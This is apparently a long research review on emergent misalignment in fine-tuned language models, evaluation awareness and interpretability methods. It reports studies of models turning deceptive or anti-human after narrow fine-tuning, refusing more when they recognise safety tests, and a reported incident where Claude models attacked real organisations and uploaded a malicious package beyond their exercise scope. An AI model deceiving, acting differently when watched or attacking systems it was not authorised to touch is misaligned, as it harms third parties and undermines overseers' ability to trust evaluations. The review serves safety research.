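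Emergent misalignment depends on more than the flawed code itself. When the user in the training data asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class, training on the same code didn't have a similar effect. Emergent misalignment also differs from a general willingness to help with anything. Models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests didn't become broadly misaligned.

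The trainers had insecure code in mind, but their examples also fit broader categories, such as "harmful answers". Training data on a single subject don't settle which category the model should learn, just as one scarlet tile didn't settle whether the pigeon was pecking at scarlet or at red.

### Why the narrow lesson is hard to learn

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, report that experts in a preregistered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment. They asked whether a model could learn the narrow behavior alone and, if so, why it normally learns the general one.

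The research update *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* reports that training a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice led it to give bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Adding good advice on other subjects didn't limit the bad behavior to medicine. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad, and with less bad data than that, it didn't learn either the bad medical advice or the broader misalignment well.

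A penalty worked better. The researchers trained the model to minimize

loss on bad medical advice + k × divergence from the original model on other subjects

The loss is low when the model gives the training answers a high probability. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when the fine-tuned and original models give the same probabilities to every next word, and k sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. With a strong penalty, the model gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions but no misaligned answers to the general ones, so it can represent the narrow category.

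With a weaker penalty, a model could also score 0% on the general questions, but it became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the change that training had made. It had learned the general behavior too weakly to show, so a score of 0% doesn't necessarily mean that a model hasn't learned it.

The researchers compared the narrow and general solutions in three ways:

- *Efficiency* is how low the loss gets for a given size of change to the model. They scaled each learned change up and down and measured the loss at each size. The general solution reached a lower loss on the medical training data, and usually needed a smaller change to do so.
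- *Stability* is how well a solution survives random disturbance. They replaced the learned change x with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is random noise at right angles to x and ε sets the amount of noise. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution.
- *Persistence* is whether the solution lasts without the penalty. When they removed the penalty from a narrowly misaligned model and continued training on the medical data, the model became broadly misaligned.

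A model trained to give bad advice on everything (a generalist) can do better at giving bad medical advice than one trained to give bad advice only on medical questions (a specialist). One of the researchers suggested that this is because of the loss, which for each answer is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to that answer. This loss rises steeply as p approaches 0, so one very low probability can outweigh many slightly higher ones. Suppose the generalist gives every bad answer a probability of 0.90. The specialist gives 0.95 on 19 medical questions out of 20, but misclassifies the last one, about jaw pain, as dental and gives the bad answer only 0.05. The specialist's average probability is slightly higher, at 0.905, but its average loss is 0.20, compared with 0.11 for the generalist.

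This is still a hypothesis, and one commenter doubted that models often fail to recognize medical questions. Another pointed out that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a solution found under an extra penalty tends to fit the training data less well. The persistence test partly answers this objection, since training without the penalty could have left the model at the narrow solution. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also looked for a narrower solution without a penalty. They tried 29 schedules for changing the learning rate (the size of each training step) on one model and one set of financial advice. No schedule gave clearly better behavior on other subjects for the same or lower training loss.

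None of this explains why "harmful on every subject" is such an easy category for the model to learn in the first place.

### How broad is "broad"?

Training on insecure code has a weak effect on many models. One model from Alibaba gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time after this training, and incoherent ones 33%. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, an earlier post from Soligo and Turner's team, reports up to 40% misaligned answers and over 99% coherent ones after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. The model trained on sports advice rarely just repeated its training data, since 90% of its misaligned answers weren't about sport.

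A reader, Peter Johnson, objected that this was no longer broad generalization. The new datasets and many of the test questions consist of people asking for advice, so in his view the model had only moved from one kind of bad advice to another. Johnson also noted that GPT-4o's 20% came from questions the original researchers had selected. On questions they had registered in advance, the rate was 5.7%, about the same as the 5.2% for a model trained to comply with harmful requests.

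Soligo replied that the team divides domains by subject, so a model that learns to recommend the wrong vitamin and then advises someone to murder her husband has generalized broadly, even though both answers are advice. Johnson answered that "bad advice" still seemed a much smaller category than one that includes both flawed code and advice to commit murder.

Soligo and Johnson agree about the results but group the questions differently, Soligo by subject and Johnson partly by the form of the exchange. One way to compare these groupings is by how well they predict where misalignment appears. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested the effect of form by rewriting training data while keeping the content, for example by turning a false claim about who may donate blood into a computer function that returns the same claim. Advice produced more misalignment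 than code, and changing the format cut the rate by 52.5% on average. Johnson therefore seems right that form matters a great deal, but misalignment also spreads easily across subjects, which surprised the experts.

*We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* argues that if a model trained on risky financial advice gives more of it when someone asks about money, the model has only learned its task. Counting such answers as emergent misalignment makes the effect look broader than it is.

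### Eight behaviors instead of one rate

The effect may also need a finer description. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight behaviors separately. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and tested the resulting 104 models on 3,202 items. For each dataset, they left out test items on the same subject as the training data.

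They measured each change as a share of the room left for the behavior to increase:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 0% to 20% is a shift of 0.20, and so is a rise from 50% to 60%. For 12 of the 13 datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. (The control for insecure code used mostly different prompts.) These are the average shifts:

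| Behavior | After harmful data | After control data |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| Hallucination (made-up facts) | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Discrimination | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Anti-human sentiment | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Abusive content | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Dangerous content | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| Sycophancy | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | 0.04 | −0.02 |

The controls show that the harmful answers, not the prompts or the mere fact of fine-tuning, caused most of the change.

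Domingues and colleagues then gave every fine-tuned model the original eight questions and compared the results. The single rate tracked the overall amount of change well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but poorly predicted which behaviors changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, the median pair differed by 0.28 on the behavior where it differed most, compared with about 0.07 expected from sampling noise alone.

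There are only 5,356 possible pairs, so for this many to match exactly, a large share of the models probably scored zero on the eight questions. A model that hadn't changed and one that had only become more deceptive could both score zero. Such a pair would show that the questions missed a change, not that two equally misaligned models were misaligned in different ways. Among models with the highest rates, the profiles looked much more alike.

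Much of the difference also comes from deception. Of the identical pairs that differed by more than 0.20 on some behavior, 63% differed most on deception. Deception was already common before fine-tuning, so the formula magnifies its increases. In Gemma-4-31B, for example, a rise of 12 percentage points became a shift of 0.43. The automated graders also agreed with a human less often about deception than about most other behaviors.

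Averaged over the eight models, training on sycophantic answers and training on incorrect financial advice led to nearly the same rate on the original questions, 17% and 18%. But the sycophantic data caused more than twice the overall shift across the eight behaviors, a difference that is hard to dismiss. Anyone who looked only at the rate on the original questions would treat the two datasets as the same cause.

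Whether one category is enough depends on how the behaviors vary together. Domingues and colleagues propose measuring this by the effective number of dimensions. They calculate how strongly each behavior's shifts correlate with every other's and break the variation down into eight uncorrelated patterns of sizes λ₁ to λ₈. Then

effective dimensions = (λ₁ + ... + λ₈)² / (λ₁² + ... + λ₈²)

The result is 1 if all eight behaviors rise and fall together, 8 if they vary independently, and 2 if they form two unrelated groups of four, with the behaviors within each group rising and falling together. A result near 1 would support a single category, and a higher result would support several.

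Before calculating the correlations, the researchers subtract each dataset's average profile. This removes differences between datasets and leaves mostly variation between models trained on the same data. If some models are more susceptible to all the behaviors, as Ministral-3-14B seems to be, the behaviors will look strongly correlated even if different datasets teach different things. A low number would therefore not justify merging the behaviors when comparing datasets.

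The rate on the original questions explains 79% of the variation in anti-human sentiment and 77% in hallucination, but only 43% in sycophancy and 28% in deception. Sycophancy and deception therefore often don't follow the general trend. Within sycophancy, agreement with users' political views increased, but the tendency to abandon an answer when asked "Are you sure?" hardly changed.

### A character, an intention or a resemblance

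Researchers disagree about what these models learn, and in each of the main accounts a different variable is the proportional cause of the harmful answers.

On the *persona* account, a model learns many kinds of character from the text it first trains on, and fine-tuning on harmful answers strengthens the bad ones. The proportional cause is then whether the fine-tuning data fit a bad character. Insecure code and bad medical advice are two ways of fitting one, as scarlet and crimson are two shades of red. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) supports this account with its finding that incorrect advice on health, law, car repair and several other subjects led to similar amounts of misalignment.

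Interventions inside the network also support the persona explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions in a model before fine-tuning. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) produced rates of up to 62% by steering with single features related to traits such as sarcasm and deception. The researchers called these directions personas, but a direction that simply represented harmful answers would produce the same results.

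*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes another version of this account, in which fine-tuning may damage the model's ability to keep different characters apart, as well as making its usual character worse.

According to the *intent* account, the proportional cause is whether the assistant in the training data seems to mean harm. The best evidence for this account is the experiment in which the users in the training data asked for insecure code and the misalignment largely disappeared. The account may also explain why subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, since a subtle error can look more deliberate.

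Apparent intent has more trouble explaining other cases. Li and colleagues found misalignment after training models on answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports misalignment after training on sequences of numbers written by a misaligned model, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The remaining numbers don't seem to show any intent to harm. Apparent intent may be one cause of the misalignment, but it doesn't seem to be required.

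These two accounts may both be correct. A sign of bad intent in the training data could strengthen a bad character in the model, which then produces the harmful answers. The person who chooses the training data would want to know about the sign of bad intent, while the person who monitors the finished model would want to know about the character.

Li and colleagues defend a third account, based on *similarity*. They recorded the original model's activations for the training prompts and for 822 prompts from real users, and measured

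distance = 1 − cosine(test prompt, average training prompt)

After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data got more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. On this view, the proportional cause of a harmful answer is that the model learned to give harmful answers to similar prompts. Betley and colleagues had noticed a similar effect in models trained on insecure code, which were more misaligned when asked to answer in the form of Python code.

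The figure of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because it comes from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer where the relationship was strongest. In three of the four datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues predicted scores for individual prompts from activations before fine-tuning and could explain 20% to 50% of the variation.

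Distance is also an ambiguous variable. When Li and colleagues added random fragments of text to the end of a question, the harm scores for the different versions varied by 50 to 75 points out of 100, and distance predicted almost none of this variation.

Similarity between prompts cannot be the whole cause either; the nature of the answers must matter too. The controls in EMERGE mostly used the same prompts as the harmful datasets, so they were just as far from the test questions, but they caused almost no misalignment.

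### Telling the accounts apart

Li and colleagues argue against the persona account by comparing fine-tuned models with models they had only told to be evil. On a broader set of prompts, harm fell with distance in the fine-tuned models, with an average correlation of −0.75, compared with only −0.08 in the models told to be evil. But the results varied widely by model. For Olmo, the two correlations were nearly the same, −0.65 and −0.66, while for Gemma the correlation was +0.69 under the evil instruction.

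The persona account could also fit a link between bad behavior and a prompt's distance from the training data. Perhaps fine-tuning strengthens a bad character mainly on prompts like those in the training data. The persona account would then describe the character the model takes on, and similarity to the training data would describe which prompts bring it out.

A second argument seems stronger. If every harmful dataset strengthens the same character, the same direction in the activations should control misalignment whatever the dataset. Soligo and colleagues found a shared direction, but Li and colleagues found that it doesn't extend to all data. In Olmo, the directions for bad medical and financial advice had a cosine of 0.77, while those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction from it reduced its misalignment from 4.5% to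 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from it raised its misalignment to 15.3%. At least in this model, "a bad character" looks too coarse a description, because insecure code and bad advice affect the model differently.

Vetter and colleagues offer further evidence that the form of the training data matters. Fine-tuning on documents written by people didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers made from the same content did. The human origin of the documents is probably not the reason, since Zhang and colleagues caused broad misalignment with human answers from a chemistry forum. The most downvoted answers had more effect, but even the most upvoted had some. Less obvious features of the data can matter too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to remove misalignment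 almost at once.

A hybrid account may fit best, in which the proportional cause is the similarity of the training data to toxic features, not to the test prompts. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, start from the fact that a network stores many features in overlapping directions, so training that strengthens one also strengthens its neighbors. They found that features linked to harmful training data lie closer to toxic features than those linked to harmless data do. Removing the training examples nearest to toxic features reduced misalignment by 34.5%, much more than removing examples at random.

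An experiment that kept the user's questions fixed and changed only the answers could help to separate the three main accounts. Suppose we fine-tune copies of a model on the same medical questions with three kinds of answer. The accounts predict roughly the following:

| Answers in the training data | Persona | Intent | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice, with signs that the assistant knows it is harmful | Broad misalignment | Broad misalignment | Misalignment mainly on similar prompts |
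| The same advice, quoted in good faith from an outdated textbook | Little misalignment | Little misalignment | Misalignment mainly on similar prompts |
| Correct advice, in the voice of a cruel character | Broad misalignment | Little misalignment | A cruel tone, mainly on similar prompts |

The second row distinguishes the similarity account from the other two, and the third distinguishes the persona account from the intent account. The test questions should range from medical advice to programming to show how quickly the effect fades across topics. Researchers should also score each behavior separately, because otherwise a cruel tone and a dangerous lie could both count as "misaligned".

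## Distinctions a model draws that people have no word or variable for

Most proposed causes of emergent misalignment, such as a bad character or an intent to harm, have ordinary English names. The similarity account is an exception, because it groups prompts by their activations whether or not people would see a resemblance. Researchers mostly test variables they can name. If a model responds to a distinction that has no name, they may never test it, or they may find something close to it and call it by the nearest familiar word.

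Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing new words, or neologisms, for such distinctions. They assume that people and models form different concepts, even where they seem to share one, such as "positive sentiment" or "good code".

They argue that familiar words encourage confirmation bias. When OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, they called it the "sentiment neuron". The name makes it easy to assume that the unit tracks what people mean by sentiment. A new label, such as "sentiment-M" for the machine's version, would remind researchers to look for differences between the two. A new label would also have been useful in the image experiments, where what researchers called "texture" included small shapes.

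Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also think that words tend to develop at a useful level of detail. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would hardly ever be used twice, while "thing" applies to everything and conveys almost nothing. The words people keep using are somewhere in between. This is similar to proportionality, which fits a description to one effect, but a word has to be useful in many conversations. In the invented example of the four-day week, the best grouping of prompts changed once praise counted as an effect, so no single word for a group of prompts could have suited both purposes.

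### Would the old words do?

One opposing view is that the differences will disappear as models grow. Language models have gone from writing barely coherent paragraphs to writing poems and working code, so perhaps larger ones will end up with our concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* gives this view some support. It reports that many human chess concepts can be read from the activations of AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself.

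Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that a meaningless change to a prompt can drastically change a model's answer for reasons nobody can follow, and that the concepts of models that outperform people will differ from ours even more. This sensitivity is good evidence that models' concepts already differ from ours. The prediction is less convincing, because a program can outperform people by calculating further ahead with the same concepts people use.

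Others think we already have all the words we need, because we can combine them to describe anything new. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that any concept may be describable this way, but say the description could be long and awkward, as if we had to describe a house every time instead of saying "house". Their argument is therefore about convenience, which is a weaker claim than the title of their paper. They could have added that people can name something before they understand it, as doctors do when they name a syndrome years before anyone knows its cause.

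Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim respond to researchers who would rather have a complete map of a network's circuits, or an exact account of its mechanism with no abstraction. They point out that biologists have mapped the whole nervous system of a small worm and still don't understand how it works. They also ask which level an exact account would describe: layers, single units, computer code, silicon or atoms. Nobody wants an explanation in terms of atoms, so everyone accepts some abstraction.

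These replies seem right, and Yablo would agree that a full list of a network's numbers includes much that makes no difference to any given behavior. But the replies show that we should leave out some detail, not that we should keep only what fits into a word. A map of circuits could also reveal divisions that nobody had thought of, and it would then be a source of new words rather than an alternative to them.

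### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

If models draw distinctions that people don't, it should be possible to find one and teach it to someone. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried this with chess. They searched for concepts as follows:

1. They chose positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.
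2. AlphaZero considers many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers compared the activations z⁺ along the continuation it preferred with the activations z⁻ along those it rejected, and looked for a direction v such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step. They favored directions that involve few of the network's units. (If the plan was to avoid something, they reversed the inequality.)
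3. They checked that each concept was teachable. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right moves in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.
4. They checked that each concept was new, by testing whether they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from activations on AlphaZero's games than from activations on human games. This eliminated 27.1% of the remainder.

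Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions in some form of the game, then took part in a study. Each tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
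|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the grandmasters learned the particular concepts. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's strange solutions, a grandmaster might just start looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level are less prone to it because they look for unobvious moves anyway. For the computer students, they ran a control and found that training on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less than training on examples of the concept. They had no such control for the grandmasters, but researchers could add one by having some grandmasters study one concept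 and take the test on another.

The scoring may also have missed some learning. According to the 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles and then chose a different move.

The preprint also describes a test of whether AlphaZero uses directions of this kind. Strengthening the direction for a strategic theme could make AlphaZero solve more puzzles on that theme. But chess players had already named these themes, so the test doesn't directly show that AlphaZero uses the new concepts.

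The new concepts are hard to describe. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king enough for a queen sacrifice to work later. Chess players have words for each part of this plan, and provoking a weakness is a well-known idea. The new element seems to be the combination and when to use it. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what this puzzle has in common with another one for the same concept.

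The results support Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim's premise more than their remedy. The grandmasters seem to have learned something from AlphaZero, but they learned it from examples, without new words.

### A "lack" answer

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, instead taught a language model new words. A language model first turns each word, or part of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers added a word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, and initially gave it the embedding of an unrelated word. They added "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the blank, to 700 questions and paired each question with three answers that shared some feature, such as being one sentence long. Training then adjusted the new word's embedding to make such answers more likely.

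The rest of the model stayed frozen, so it responds exactly as before to any prompt that doesn't contain the new word. This makes the intervention unusually clean, since fine-tuning normally changes the model's responses to other prompts too.

The researchers then asked the model what the new word meant, which they call self-verbalization. For a word trained on wrong answers, the model described "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", although it had never seen a description of the word. A model can easily make up a definition, so they checked each one by *plug-in evaluation*. They replaced the new word in the prompt with the definition and measured whether the replies changed in the same way:

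gap closed = (score with the word or definition − usual score) / (score of training answers − usual score)

They tried two kinds of definition: a single synonym, and a longer description that a larger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, wrote after reading Gemma's answers to a questionnaire about the word.

| Feature of the training answers | New word | Longer description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
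| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |

In an early trial, the researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the new word it had learned for one-sentence answers, and the list included "lack". When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's median reply from 37 sentences to 4, although Gemini had never been trained on the new word. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that has the same effect on models as another word but that people see as unrelated to it.

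An experimenter who wanted to know what makes Gemma brief would try "short" and "concise", and would probably not think to group "lack" with them. Another of the suggested synonyms, "record", didn't shorten replies, so the effect isn't just a reaction to any odd request. But "lack" is only a partial synonym, since it closed about 65% of the gap between Gemma's usual replies and the one-sentence answers. Both models come from Google, so similar training may explain why the effect carried over. The researchers relied on their own sense of English to judge that "lack" is unrelated to brevity, but some people might also give a short reply if a stranger asked them for a "lack answer".

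Other synonyms probably show less about what the model learned. For the word trained on frequent use of "like", Gemma suggested "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The researchers had initialized that word with the embedding of "single", so Gemma seems to have given synonyms for the initial word. Similarly, the word for short answers started as "accurate", and its synonyms were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical".

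A high score in plug-in evaluation doesn't guarantee a good definition either. The longer description of the word for wrong answers scored 127%, but it included instructions to reply with a random word or string of characters. Such a reply is wrong, but it isn't much like a plausible wrong answer. The evaluation measures only one effect, which very different instructions can produce.

In nearly all these experiments, people chose the concept and wrote the instructions that produced the training answers. The method therefore tests whether people and models can communicate about a concept more than whether people can discover one. The closest to an exception is a word for answers that Gemini finds more probable than a reference answer, since nobody decided what such answers should look like. With the trained word, Gemma produced them 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained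 five examples instead. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had earlier trained a word on the answers that a Gemma model itself rated highest. When they asked for "extremely" good answers in this sense, the model rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not" good ones. Each word lets people ask for such answers, but they still have to work out what the answers have in common.

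### Does the model take this to be a test?

Experimenters may have a name for a distinction but no variable for it, such as whether the model represents its situation as a test. They easily overlook this one because every prompt they send is a test, so they have no ordinary use to compare with. But if this distinction affects behavior, a finding such as "the model refuses to explain how to make explosives" may not hold for ordinary users.

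Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests when it takes them to be a test and 60% when it doesn't. If it recognizes 80% of an experimenter's prompts as tests, she will measure a refusal rate of

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%

If the model mistakes only 5% of real requests for tests, it will refuse 61.5% of harmful requests in real use. Her measurement is accurate, but "the model refuses 84% of harmful requests" describes the model badly because it averages over a variable she left out.

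Models can often tell tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of both and asked which were which. For a random pair with one transcript of each kind, the chance that a model rated the test as more test-like ranged from 76% to 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. *EvalDetectBench* also summarizes an earlier study by Needham and colleagues, which found up to 83% overall and 95% for agent transcripts.

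These figures depend on how they are measured, and a set of questions that works well for one model can work badly for another. Every model also judged real conversations to be more real when a Claude model had written the replies, and which model wrote them explained 11% of the variation in these judgments. So a model that seems to recognize tests may partly be recognizing a writing style.

"Is this a test?" may be more than one question. GPT-5.4 almost never said that the motivation for two sets of realistic work tasks was to measure performance. When asked about the origin of the same transcripts, it classified them as tests at least 89% of the time. The two answers are compatible, since a benchmark can consist of real work. But two experimenters who each asked only one of these questions could reach opposite conclusions about whether the model saw the tasks as tests.

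A model that can recognize a test may not mention it unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open models, whose activations researchers can inspect. In each model, a probe at the best layer scored above 70% at separating test prompts from real ones. Yet when the models answered questions from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's replies showed no sign that it took them to be a test. The probe's score for a prompt also hardly predicted whether the reply would mention testing. Since the real prompts came from ordinary chats, the probe may have mostly detected the kind of question rather than whether the model was being tested. But adding the probe's direction to the activations made models mention tests more often, so the direction has some connection to testing.

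### Which kind of test?

It is less clear how much recognizing a test changes what a model does. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) sampled 500 replies from Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful requests. They chose requests that had often led the model to mention being tested, so these rates aren't typical. They then sorted the replies by what the model wrote in its reasoning before it answered:

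| What the reasoning mentions | Replies | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 17,889 | 34.7% |
| A test of its abilities | 2,863 | 42.6% |
| A test of its safety | 3,008 | 79.8% |
| Both kinds of test | 1,982 | 54.1% |
| A test of an unspecified kind | 1,103 | 77.2% |

"Mentions a test" is too coarse a variable for refusal, just as "agrees with the user" was too coarse for sycophancy. The model refused more than twice as often when it mentioned a test of its safety as when it mentioned no test, but only slightly more often when it mentioned a test of its abilities. If we combine the two kinds of test, the model refused in 62% of the replies that mention a test and 35% of the others, which could lead us to conclude that models behave better when they notice any test.

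Different requests don't fully explain the difference. When Zhuang and Aranguri averaged over requests, the model complied in 57.3% of replies that mentioned a test of its abilities and 25.2% of those that mentioned a test of its safety. But this is a correlation, and a model already inclined to refuse may be more likely to describe the request as a test of its safety. The researchers also inserted sentences about testing into the model's reasoning, which could have shown whether such mentions affect compliance, but their paper contradicts itself about which kind of sentence made the model comply more.

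Other studies disagree about the size of the effect, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes several of them. Abdelnabi and Salem steered models' activations toward or away from recognizing a test, and the models' behavior changed in different directions depending on the model. Knecht and colleagues added or removed statements about testing in models' reasoning and found small effects at most. Deckenbach and colleagues found that training models on information about safety tests may make them behave more safely even if they never mention a test.

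These results may be compatible, because the researchers intervened on different things. Deleting the sentence "this looks like a test" doesn't necessarily stop the model from treating the prompt as a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Nayan and colleagues in which recognizing a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it varied independently. If the model still recognizes the test after the sentence is deleted, Knecht and colleagues' result shows that the statement has little effect, but not how much effect the recognition has.

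An experimenter who can't tell whether a model has recognized a test can still vary how much the prompt looks like one. She could send the same harmful request in a benchmark's format and in the middle of a long, untidy conversation, and report the refusal rate for each. If the rates match, recognizing a test probably matters little for that request. If they differ, she has to check whether the cause is the appearance of a test or another difference between the prompts, such as length.

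### Real systems that a model called simulated

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during security exercises. The instructions described a fictional target and said the models had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. The obvious explanation was that the models thought the real systems were part of the simulation, and Anthropic at first said this appeared to be why they attacked.

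In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) added a fourth incident and withdrew that explanation, because it had relied on the models' statements about their situation. The most detailed evidence concerns Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. Throughout, it wrote that its environment was simulated.

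Anthropic took the outputs that Mythos 5 had received during the incident and showed them, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated an output as a sign of the real internet in only about 1% of its steps. So whether Mythos 5 classifies an output as real depends heavily on what came before it, and testing this ability in isolation would have poorly predicted how the model used it during the incident.

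The researchers then reran the model from the point where it decided to upload the package, and edited the evidence it saw. When they added signs of a real system, the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it continued the attack stayed at about 45%. This result doesn't fit well with the explanation that the model attacked because it thought the target was simulated.

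A stronger intervention did work. When a line in the output stated that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. For this model, "signs that the system is real" is an ambiguous variable because its effect depends on whether the signs leave any room for doubt. The timing of a reminder to attack only the systems named in the task also mattered. The reminder stopped the model in 90% of runs when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more steps since. Anthropic cautions that these runs started partway through an exercise, so the model may partly have been continuing what it had already begun.

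The distinction between real and simulated fits Claude Opus 4.7 even less well. The model recognized that its target was a real company and attacked anyway. It assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise network. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An experimenter who varied only whether the target looked real could have missed that permission mattered to Opus 4.7 and concluded that nothing about the target did.

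## Variables inside the network: matching a causal model to its activations

Experimenters who change only a model's inputs can miss a variable they never thought to vary, as they might have missed permission in the case of Claude Opus 4.7. Researchers with access to a network can read and change every activation, so perhaps they could find the model's own variables by looking inside. The most precise method for this is causal abstraction, which checks whether a simple causal model predicts the effects of changing the network's activations. It is stricter than probing, but researchers still have to choose how to translate activations into variables, and with enough freedom in that choice they can find almost any variable in almost any network.

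### Swapping a sum

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and always gets the right total. Its outputs then can't show in which order it adds them. Here are two simple causal models of what it might do:

- *left first*: S = a + b, then output = S + c
- *right first*: T = b + c, then output = a + T

To test them, we can run the network on one input, record the activations that we think carry the intermediate sum, and paste them into a run on another input. Researchers call this an interchange intervention. Suppose we take activations from a run on 4, 5 and 8 and paste them into a run on 1, 2 and 3, which would normally give 6. The output we should expect depends on what those activations carry:

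| What the activations carry | Value pasted in | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| b + c | 13 | 1 + 13 = 14 |
| a alone | 4 | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The whole total | 17 | 17 |
| Nothing the network uses | – | 6 |

An output of 12 supports *left first*. One swap isn't enough, because with 4, 5 and 6, both models would have predicted 12. Researchers therefore make many swaps and report how often the output matches the prediction, a rate they call interchange intervention accuracy.

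The last row shows why this test is stricter than a probe. A probe could read a + b from activations that have no effect on the answer, but swapping those activations would leave the output at 6.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a general definition. The simple model is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention in an agreed set,

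translation of (network after the intervention) = simple model after (translation of the intervention)

So it shouldn't matter whether we intervene on the network and then translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the simple model.

### Alignment maps

The intermediate sum need not sit in any one neuron. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with activations

g1 = S + 2c  
g2 = 2S − c

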